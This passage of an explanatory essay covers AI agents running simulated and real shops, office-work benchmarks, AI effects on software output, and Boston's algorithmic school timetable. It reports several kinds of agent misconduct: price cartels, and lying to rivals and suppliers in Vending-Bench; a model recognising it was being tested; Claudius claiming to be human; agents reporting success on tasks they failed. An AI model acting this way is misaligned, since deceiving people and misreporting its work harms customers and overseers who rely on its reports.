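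| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |

The record had been rising by about $822 a month, according to a trend line fitted by Andon Labs. At that rate, models would need nearly five more years to reach $63,000. Since July the record has risen faster, by about $5,300 in four months. The $63,000 human figure is only an estimate of what a good strategy could earn, so it does not show that a typical shopkeeper would beat the best models.

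Newer models do not always do better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428. Running it for the simulated year cost $104 in fees to its developer, compared with $810 for GPT-6 Astra.

Claude Fable 5.2, an even newer model, came 12th with $9,628. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the model recognised the test and recalled the paper describing it. Fable treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. Its suspicion was partly justified, since the simulator does include dishonest suppliers. But it placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score. A model that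 recognises a test may behave differently in a real shop, so Fable's result is weak evidence about how well it would run one.

### Price cartels

In another version of the test, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other. Some have agreed to keep prices high. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Opus also sent its competitors to expensive suppliers, and several simulated months later denied having done so.

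In July 2026 Andon Labs reported on games between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to Inc. Russia, Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when they cost $1.50 to buy. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus sold no water that night and matched the new price the next day. Sol then complained to the game's management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus.

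By breaking the deal, Sol could make more money until the others matched its price. Suppose the three machines sell 30 bottles a day between them. If they all charge $2.15, each sells ten and makes 10 × $0.65 = $6.50. A machine that drops to $2.14 and takes every customer makes 30 × $0.64 = $19.20. Once the other two match it, each makes $6.40, slightly less than under the deal.

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. It broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi one. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, but the models knew they were in a simulation, and management accepted complaints but never acted on them. Petersson replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, and that nobody has shown that AI models can.

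Opus 5.5 considered colluding about 30 times and refused every time, but it did lie to suppliers. In one run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, and the rival matched that price. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers. Lying does not seem necessary for a high score, since Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it made more money than any of the other three.

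### Project Vend

*Project Vend* tested the same job in the real world. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, named Claudius, lost money. Employees talked it into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes well below cost. It also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

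Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) report on the second phase describes a more successful business. Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, keep records on customers and collect payment before ordering. Losing weeks became rare, and Claudius also opened shops in Anthropic's New York and London offices.

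Anthropic changed the model and the tools together, so it is unclear exactly how much each helped. Anthropic lists procedures among the most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its new instructions required it to research both before replying. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic.

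Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash, which helped much less and may have done harm. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. On some nights the two agents drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful, perhaps because it had a separate job.

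Claudius and Cash also missed a legal problem. An employee asked to fix a price in advance for a large amount of onions in January, and Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If onions cost more than that in January, the shop would pay the employee the difference, and if they cost less, the employee would pay the shop. The Onion Futures Act, an American law from 1958, bans this kind of contract. The agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the law.

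Claudius was just as easy to mislead about its own management. When it held a vote on a name for the AI boss, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague then said that everyone in their part of the company had voted for it, and Claudius accepted the claim without evidence. After someone proposed "Big Mihir" instead, Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to give the job back to Cash.

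In late 2025 Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom. The agents started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the reporters manipulated the machine into giving away all its stock. They were trying to make it fail, which few ordinary customers do. But Anthropic admits that its own shop did better partly because employees had grown tired of pressing for deals, so the later profits reflect easier customers as well as improved agents.

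### Andon Market

In 2026 Andon Labs put an AI agent called Luna in charge of a physical shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of the city, and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna uses Anthropic's Claude models. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April.

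Luna handled much of the setup. It found painters on the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes how Luna advertised jobs and held about 20 video interviews with its camera off. Most lasted 5 to 15 minutes. Luna turned down computer science students because they had no retail experience, and hired two full-time workers.

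Luna was worse at judging what people would buy. Early on, it ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). It also scheduled too few staff for a busy weekend, according to the Ukrainian site bzh.life's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. By then the shop had lost about $13,000, and Luna calculated that the shop needed to make about $500 a day to break even.

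If Luna's figure of $500 a day referred to sales, it was probably too optimistic. Rent is about $250 a day. Andon Market's website has listed 56 opening hours a week, and employing one worker for those hours at San Francisco's minimum wage of about $19 an hour would cost another $150 a day. That leaves $100 a day for stock, electricity and everything else.

Luna predicted a profit within three months. Its owners said in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that this was unlikely, and they were right. The shop's account fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to the Russian magazine Profile.ru's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*. That is a fall of about $7,800 a month, slightly more than the rent. If the account pays the rent, sales have covered most of the other costs, but the business is doing much worse if Andon Labs pays the rent separately.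 Some of the money went on fittings and stock that the shop may still have.

The shop attracted much more attention in August, when *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, so it let the lateness continue for months.

People had a large part in the decision to dismiss the worker. A member of Andon Labs' staff told Luna to find and read its forgotten policy. Luna noticed the pattern and recommended a formal warning. The staff member replied that there had already been several formal talks with the worker, and asked Luna to consider whether the job was really right for this person. Petersson has admitted that this was a leading question, according to Profile.ru. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs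 reviewed the decision and carried it out.

Petersson thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner. *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!*, in the Indian newspaper Sakshi, includes a post in which Andon Labs said Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8. The article adds that most models would have done the same. Luna was no stricter in July, when it was running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. An employee warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, which Luna recorded as "no issue".

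In mid-August the shop was making sales but no profit. In September, Slashdot summarized a visit to the shop by the local news site SFGate. The summary's headline described a shop that had no customers, sold nothing useful and was losing money fast. One visit cannot show how busy a shop usually is, but the description fits the falling account balance.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, with an agent called Mona in charge. Mona again handled hiring well. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers.

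Buying food went less well. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of tinned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

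Mona also ran into a problem that better judgement could not have solved. Many Swedish companies ask customers to identify themselves with BankID, a digital identity that an AI cannot hold. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026), Mona could not look for the cheapest electricity and signed a three-year fixed-price contract with the energy company Vattenfall, which did not ask for BankID. This requirement clearly limits access, and it affects AI far more than a Swedish café owner. But a person could have signed on Mona's behalf, and a rule change could remove the obstacle.

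### Which mistakes newer models still make

The failures fall into five groups, and newer models have improved on some much more than others.

| Kind of failure | Example | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Luna lost its attendance policy | Better in the simulator, though Fable 5.2 still had lapses |
| Eagerness to please | Claudius gave unwise discounts | Luna still excused lateness in July 2026 |
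| Legal knowledge | The onion contract | Opus 5.5 refused to fix prices, but this tests only one kind of law |
| Judging demand | Candles and tinned tomatoes | No clear improvement in real shops |
| Manipulation by people | The false election and the newsroom test | More careful with simulated suppliers, but untested against determined reporters |

Routine trading has improved most. GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier before settling what it was ordering, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also overpaid for soda, at $2.40 a can. The best models now find good prices and work as steadily at the end of the simulated year as at the start. Fable 5.2 treats nearly everyone with suspicion, which suggests that a developer who corrects a model's excessive trust can make it too suspicious.

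Eagerness to please is harder to assess, because Claude models have behaved differently in real shops and in the simulator. Claudius gave refunds and credits freely, and Luna told a late employee not to worry. In the simulator, Opus 5 ignored customers who were owed refunds, and Opus 5.5 refused to refund them. Anthropic suspects that the generosity comes from training its models to be helpful. The simulated agents may have been harsh because they were instructed that only their final balance counts, or because they knew the customers were not real. Either way, a high score in the simulator is weak evidence of how an agent will treat staff and customers who can plead with it.

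The Onion Futures Act is a well-known oddity, so Claude had probably read about it during training. The mistake with the onion contract may have come from not thinking to check the law, rather than simply from not knowing it. A rule that sends every unusual contract to a lawyer, or to a second agent with that one task, might have caught it. Claudius benefited from a similar rule about prices. These ordinary business remedies suggest that some of the failures come from how people set up the agents.

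The simulator helps least with demand. Its sales follow a formula, so a model can learn from one week's results how customers will react the next. No known formula predicts what candle buyers in Cow Hollow will do, and Luna cannot stand in the shop and watch what people pick up. But it can ask the staff for photographs and opinions, and Mona could have asked whether the café had a stove. This failure is partly due to how little an agent can learn from a real shop, which provides only one slow trial. The rest is due to not asking, which better models or instructions could fix.

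### Why the shops' losses are hard to interpret

The shop's losses do not show that Luna is worse than an average shopkeeper, because no person has run a similar shop with the same budget, street and rent. New shops often lose money under human owners too, and the $7,500 monthly rent is hard to cover by selling candles and board games. The forgotten policy and the surplus candles were still avoidable mistakes.

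Profit was not the owners' main aim either. Backlund and Petersson told Observer that they wanted to find out what AI can and cannot handle, so they had reason to leave some mistakes uncorrected. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. The shop's website has advertised a front-page article in The New York Times. The publicity probably brought in customers an ordinary boutique would not have had, but it may also have brought in people who came to look at the AI and bought nothing.

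Human help makes the agents look more independent than they are. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the company's staff would order goods and restock vending machines for a fee when an agent asked. In Project Vend's second phase, Claudius still had to go through a person to buy anything. Luna has a human liaison, and a separate system alerts staff if Luna breaks its rules. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post under Luna's name, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day but asks "the Board" when its tools break or it is unsure of its strategy. Andon Labs also formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. That protects them from Luna's mistakes, but it means Luna cannot save money by cutting their shifts, as some human managers would.

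Andon Labs plans to keep replacing Luna's model as better ones come out. If sales rise after a change, the cause may be the new model, the Christmas season or a newspaper article. To separate these causes, Andon Labs would need to run several similar shops, some with human managers, and record every time a person stepped in. Renting even ten such shops at Andon Market's rate would cost $900,000 a year, while GPT-6 Sol can run ten simulated years for about $1,000.

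## AI agents doing paid work inside firms

Experiments in which agents run shops are slow and expensive. Testing agents on office work is easier, because researchers can copy the software a firm uses, give every agent the same task and reset everything afterwards. Agents have improved rapidly on such tests since 2024, but it is less clear how much a whole firm gains when parts of its work speed up.

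### A simulated software company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 175 tasks in a simulated software start-up, in areas such as coding, project management and finance. The agents could read company documents and message colleagues played by another language model. To complete a task, an agent had to pass every checkpoint.

The best model completed 24% of the tasks with an early version of the agent software. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30% with a newer version.

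Some failures involved other people. One agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi, but the agent never contacted her and considered the task finished. Another agent needed to question someone but could not find them on the company's chat system, so it gave a different user that person's name.

The agents did better at software engineering than at administration or finance, even though many people would find the administrative and financial tasks easier. Xu and colleagues suspect this is partly because so much code is public, while firms keep their administrative records private. If so, the agents were weaker at these tasks partly because they had fewer examples to learn from. Xu and colleagues did not have people attempt the tasks, so the scores don't show how far behind an office worker the agents were.

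### Following a firm's own rules

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) is a harder test. It includes 47 simulated applications, such as email, spreadsheets and customer records, and its tasks are modelled on work that customers of the software company Zapier want to automate.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes one task in which an agent has to record a sale to Meridian Corp and tell the right team. Three customers have names beginning with "Meridian". A spreadsheet lists two euro exchange rates, and only the newer one, 1.30, is correct, so the €120,000 sale is worth $156,000. The rules about whom to tell are in an email the agent has to find. Meridian Corp's parent company also has an urgent complaint open, so another team needs to know about the sale. The agent cannot ask anyone for help, and it fails the task if it emails the wrong team.

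The best model in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 51.4%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

The first scores were low partly because Shepard and Salimans had deliberately added difficulties they knew the models of the time would handle badly. Zapier publishes 600 practice tasks that developers can use for training, which may explain some of the rise. AutomationBench, like the simulated vending machine, resembles a game more than the real work does.

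Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* scores the test more generously, giving credit for each objective an agent achieves without breaking a rule. The best score on this measure rose from 48.6% in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026) to 79.3% in late November. The best models achieve 94% of the objectives if broken rules are ignored. Small errors add up when a task has many parts, so an agent that gets each of six independent steps right 94% of the time will get all six right only 69% of the time.

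A firm could still use such an agent, but someone would have to check the tasks it reported as complete as well as those where it asked for help. In the April tests, the agents usually didn't realise they had failed. Opus 4.7 reported success in 72% of the tasks it failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for pay. The projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. They include redesigning an engagement ring, animating an advertisement for a tree-care company and turning a scanned plan into a proper floor plan.

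Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's. The researchers had tried detailed checklists, but some work met every requirement and still looked unprofessional. Even without a checklist, evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time. So people can often agree on what counts as good work even when they can't write down a formula for it.

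| Agent | Share of projects completed |
|---|---|
| Manus, the best in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5, the best in July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, the best in November 2026 | 41.3% |

Some of the improvement came from better tools and bigger budgets. In 2025 the agents spent an average of $2.34 on each project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50 or $150. A second agent also criticised the work until it had no further objections or the money ran out. Firms can buy these too, so the higher scores are still a fair guide to what AI can do for them.

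The July results also showed that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. This is some evidence against Barak and Edelman's view that AI will struggle with long tasks, although even the longest projects are short compared with a ten-year business strategy.

### What the index leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues excluded open-ended jobs, work that requires a team or contact with a client, and work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. The evaluation group METR counts some similar features towards how "messy" a task is. The researchers told the agents not to ask questions, and had already gone back to the freelancers for missing information when necessary.

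A real client might see the first version of the ring and decide she wanted a different stone. Or her partner might dislike the design, and the jeweller would have to find out which of them would decide. The index tests whether an agent can make the ring once these questions are settled.

Some exclusions make the test harder for AI. The index leaves out most writing jobs, for example, because AI could already do many of them. It also compares AI with a professional who specialised in the work. Few freelancers could draw a floor plan, animate an advertisement and edit music to a professional standard, so one person attempting all 240 projects would probably get a low score too.

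The best agent's score rose from 2.5% of projects in October 2025 to 41.3% thirteen months later, so whatever had stopped AI from doing those projects was not a lasting barrier. But the common failures in 2025 were poor quality, unfinished work and corrupted files, which have little to do with institutions. AutomationBench is more relevant because much of its difficulty comes from a firm's own rules and scattered records. Scores on it have also risen quickly. Neither result shows whether agents are getting better at working with clients and colleagues.

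### More code, but not many more releases

Studies of software firms give a better idea of what happens when a larger organisation adopts AI. In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, as measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes).

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there. The average active developer made 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

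AI may not have caused the whole increase. After adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that AI had raised output by about 46%. Some other methods gave smaller estimates, one of which could have been due to chance.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and measured several stages of their work, up to the release of a finished version. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

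| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes, called commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The two studies are more consistent than they first appear. Pull requests roughly doubled in the study by He and colleagues, and Demirer and colleagues found a similar increase. The gain shrank between the pull request and the release. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in the main app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise.

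Neither study assigned AI tools at random, so keener developers may account for some of the gains. Demirer and colleagues also relied mainly on public code and could not measure the software firms write for their own use.

### How one slow stage limits the rest

Suppose a small team takes 20 working days to add a feature to its app, and AI makes writing the code four times as fast. In the last column, AI also makes reviewing the code four times as fast.

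| Stage | Without AI | Faster writing | Faster writing and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing what to build | 4 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| Writing the code | 8 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Reviewing the code | 4 days | 4 days | 1 day |
| Testing and approving the release | 4 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| Total | 20 days | 14 days | 11 days |

Writing four times as fast lets the team release only 43% more features, because 20/14 is about 1.43. In general, if a stage takes up a share s of the total time and becomes k times as fast, total output rises by a factor of

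1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Here s is 0.4 and k is 4, which gives 1/0.7, or 1.43. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team would still need 12 days for everything else, so output could rise by at most 67%.

Extra code can partly make up for a shortage of human effort, for example if developers use AI to write more automatic tests. Demirer and colleagues estimate how easily one can replace the other with a number called the elasticity of substitution. A value of zero would mean that extra code was useless without more human effort. Their estimate is 0.25, which is close to that. If code X and human effort L matter equally, the corresponding formula for output is

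Y = (½X⁻³ + ½L⁻³)^(−1/3)

When X and L are both 1, output is 1. Raising X to 2.8, to match the increase found in commits, raises output to only 1.24, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it to 1.26. The full model has several stages, but this simplified version shows why another large increase in code might add very little output.

The company that He and colleagues studied had a bottleneck in code review. Pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had to review about twice as many. The share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, though this measure would miss many kinds of defect.

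A bottleneck can therefore ease once AI takes over the next stage. AI cannot take over as easily when the delay comes from a customer who has to try the product or a regulator who has to approve it. These are limits on access, and they don't apply only to AI. A firm that hired twice as many programmers would also need more people to review their code.

### Old firms and new ones

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if the models improve quickly. Firms have to turn a new ability into a reliable product, and then change their jobs, training and procedures to use it. Their main comparison is with electricity. Factory owners gained little when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their factories around electric power, which took about 40 years. Narayanan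 and Kapoor expect the slowest changes where mistakes are dangerous, such as in medicine.

One reply is that new firms do not have to wait for old ones to change. A start-up can keep all its records where agents can read them and let agents make routine decisions from the beginning. If it serves customers better or more cheaply, it can take business from older firms that never reorganise.

He and colleagues provide some of the best recent evidence for each side. The company they studied was keen on AI and did not limit its developers' use of it, yet it needed ten months to reach its target. Output barely changed when the technology chief announced the target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more. Most firms would probably take longer than ten months. Still, that is very short compared with 40 years, and more than 70% of developers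 reported using AI every day in 2026.

The same study supports the reply about new firms, though only indirectly, because it compares old and new code within one company. AI raised developers' output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could have been due to chance. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

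A new firm avoids the internal obstacles to using AI but still faces most of the external ones, because it depends on outsiders. Developers are releasing more apps, but a growing share of them fail to attract even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the apps are poor or people need time to find them. The shops run by AI agents had no old habits to change, but they still had to attract customers, and the café in Stockholm could not get past a Swedish identity check by itself.

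### What the records leave out

Much of the knowledge that keeps a firm running is not in its manuals. An experienced office manager may know that one client always pays late but never fails to pay, or that the finance director will reject any request that arrives on a Friday. Hayek made a similar point about knowledge across an economy.

Some of this knowledge is written down but hard to find. To test how much it helps to know where to look, Shepard and Salimans gave models hints about which software functions to use in each task, but not the names or numbers to enter. Small models such as Claude Haiku completed about 80% to 100% of the tasks with the hints, whereas Haiku 4.5 completed 1.5% without them. This suggests that the models mostly failed because they could not work out which steps to take. Few firms have instructions as precise as these hints, but an agent that can search every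 message and document might work out many of the steps for itself.

An agent can also use records to learn skills that workers would struggle to explain. The customer-support assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied apparently picked up the habits of the best staff from past conversations. Learning from records works best when a firm has thousands of examples and can see how each one turned out. It would help much less with rare decisions such as mergers.

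Other knowledge is never written down. People settle sensitive matters by phone or in person, often because they do not want a record. Existing records may also be wrong. In AutomationBench the newest entry in a spreadsheet is the correct one, but in a real firm it might be a mistake that everyone there knows to ignore.

An agent can ask about such things, as a new employee would. The agents in Xu and colleagues' simulated company were bad at asking, and the newer tests don't allow questions, so they cannot show whether agents have improved. Staff may also refuse to explain their work to a system that could replace them. A new human employee would meet less of this resistance, so it could be a disadvantage specific to AI.

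Firms could also produce fewer useful records as they rely more on AI. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Such comments often explain why the team does something a particular way, so with fewer of them, new employees and AI agents may find it harder to learn the reasons behind the code.

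## Boston's school timetable

People can usually agree on whether a freelancer's work is good enough, but public bodies often have to act without such agreement. On 6 December 2017, Boston's school committee unanimously approved a plan for new school start times, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had helped to calculate with an algorithm. The city withdrew the plan 16 days later because so many parents objected. The algorithm had done what the city asked, so a better one might not have helped.

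### From bus routes to start times

Boston spent more than 10% of its $1 billion school budget on transport, and staff planned the bus routes by hand. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes an algorithm that could cut the number of buses from 650 to 530. The city was cautious and removed only 50 buses in 2017. That saved almost $5 million a year, and the average ride still took about 23 minutes.

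Changing the start times could save more. Each bus served up to three schools in a morning, so the schools had to start at different times, mostly around 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. With new start times, 450 buses would be enough.

The existing times were also hard to defend. In 1990 the city split its schools into three groups that were supposed to swap times every five years, but they never did. By 2017, 74% of high school students started before 8:00, although medical research links early starts to lost sleep and worse health among teenagers. Poorer students were more likely than others to start before 7:30.

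### How the calculation worked

For each school S and each permitted time t, the program has a variable a(S, t) that equals 1 if the school starts at that time and 0 otherwise. A school's variables must add up to 1, so every school gets exactly one start time. The city could add other constraints, such as preventing large high schools near each other from finishing at the same time, because the crowds at public transport stops might be unsafe.

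Among the timetables that meet these constraints, the program looks for the one with the lowest total penalty:

minimise w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ

Each C measures how badly a timetable does on one aim, and each weight w reflects how much the city cares about that aim. Boston's main aims were to have fewer teenagers start before 8:00, fewer young children finish after 4:00, better start times for schools with many special-education students, and lower bus costs. It also wanted to share good start times fairly. One way to do this is to penalise the squared gap between the average penalties of schools in two neighbourhoods. If the averages are 3 and 1, the fairness penalty is (3 − 1)² = 4.

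The method is related to linear programming, but every choice is yes or no, which makes the problem much harder to solve. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), by the law professor Ellen Goodman, puts the number of options at about 10¹²⁰. The program therefore starts with any timetable, picks a few schools at random and finds the best times for them while keeping all the others fixed. It repeats this until it finds no improvements, then tries again from a different starting point. In tests on invented school districts, this came close to the best timetable, though it is not guaranteed to find it.

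The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the city chose one plan. Under that plan, the share of high school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 would fall from 33% to 15%. About 54% of students in every major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00, which is a popular time. Previously, only 39% of white students started then.

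### A choice that depends on the weights

Suppose a high school and an elementary school share ten buses, so one has to start at 7:30 and the other at 8:30. If the high school starts first, 500 teenagers lose sleep. If the elementary school does, 300 young children finish at 1:30 and need more childcare.

| Timetable | Teenagers starting early | Young children finishing early | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty if young children count double |
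|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school 7:30, elementary 8:30 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Elementary 7:30, high school 8:30 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 600 |

If a young child's early finish and a teenager's early start count equally, the elementary school should start first, but if the early finish counts twice as much, the high school should. Both weightings seem reasonable. Research could measure how much sleep the teenagers lose and how much the childcare costs, and that might change some people's minds. But someone would still have to decide how to weigh the lost sleep against the childcare costs, and a faster computer would not help with that decision.

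A city can sometimes pay to avoid the choice. Both schools could start at 8:30 with ten more buses. Boston saved about $100,000 for each bus it removed, so ten more might cost $1 million a year, or about $3,300 for each of the 300 young children. The city would then have to decide whether to spend that money on teachers instead.

Fairness also has several reasonable definitions, and *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* (2018) compares timetables based on different ones. Suppose one plan moves a single school's start time by two hours and another moves ten schools' start times by 20 minutes each. The first causes less total change (120 minutes against 200), but the second is much better for the worst-affected school. Michelle Wu, then president of Boston's city council, preferred to limit the largest change for any school, and said no start time should move by more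 than an hour from one year to the next.

### Why the plan failed

The plan gave new times to 105 of the city's 125 schools, according to WBUR (2017). *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that start times at 17 elementary schools would have moved by two hours or more, and that nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the changes. Some young children would have started school at 7:15 a.m. and finished at 1:15 p.m.

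Goodman mainly blames the consultation. The school department had held 17 meetings over 18 months and reached about 10,000 people, but the meetings had not made clear how the new start times would change each family's day. Goodman suggests that parents might have accepted a revised plan if they could have tried the model themselves before the city settled on a timetable. She also admits that too many families may have found the changes unacceptable however well the city explained them.

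Another explanation is that the plan was sound but hurt the people with the most influence. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, had co-signed a newspaper article criticising the city. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* (Ito, 2018), he writes that he came to see the case differently after the researchers showed him a photo of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, although white families make up about 15% of the school population. Ito suspects that families who stood to gain were less attentive.

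This can't be the whole explanation, because the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, opposed the plan too. It pointed out that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with fixed hours, and would struggle to collect a child at 1:15 or pay for extra childcare. The city had compared start times across racial groups, but not how hard it would be for each family to adapt to a new one. Staff at a school in Mattapan, one of the city's poorer areas, also objected to moving their start time from 7:30 to 9:30, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Outcry over start times at BPS meeting in Mattapan*.

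The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) offers a third explanation, calling the dispute "a fundamentally human conflict" that no amount of computing power could solve. The city's own survey supports this, since parents disagreed widely about the best time even within a single school. At one school that started at 7:30, only 17% of parents ranked that time first, but the parents did not agree on a replacement.

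All three explanations are probably partly right. Some parents also disliked the use of an algorithm and carried signs reading "Families over algorithms". Such objections could be a disadvantage specific to AI. But a plan that moved elementary school start times by two hours would probably have caused protests even if officials had drawn it up by hand.

### Wicked problems

The planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber gave the best-known version of the third explanation in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called most public policy problems "wicked", meaning that they resist solution, unlike "tame" problems such as finding a checkmate in five moves. A wicked problem has no definitive statement and no clear point at which it is solved. Its solutions are better or worse rather than right or wrong, and each attempt affects people in ways that planners cannot fully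 undo.

Boston's timetable fits most of this description. Someone who thinks the problem is tired teenagers will want a different timetable from someone who thinks it is the cost of buses. A city therefore can't expect to settle its aims first and leave the rest to a computer. Many people in Boston supported later high school starts until they saw how the change would affect their own younger children.

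Some timetables are still better than others. If one timetable costs more than another and is worse for every family, the city can safely reject it, and an algorithm is very good at finding such cases. The difficulty arises even in the example with two schools, so it doesn't come only from the size of the problem.

### Arrow's theorem

A city might hope to avoid choosing weights by asking people to rank the options and combining their answers. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this cannot always work. Suppose a city has three equally large groups of parents:

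| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy with their current times | Current times | More buses | New timetable |
| Want teenagers to sleep later | More buses | New timetable | Current times |
| Want more money for classrooms | New timetable | Current times | More buses |

Of the three groups, two prefer the current times to more buses, two prefer more buses to the new timetable, and two prefer the new timetable to the current times. Whichever option the city picks, two of the groups would prefer the same alternative.

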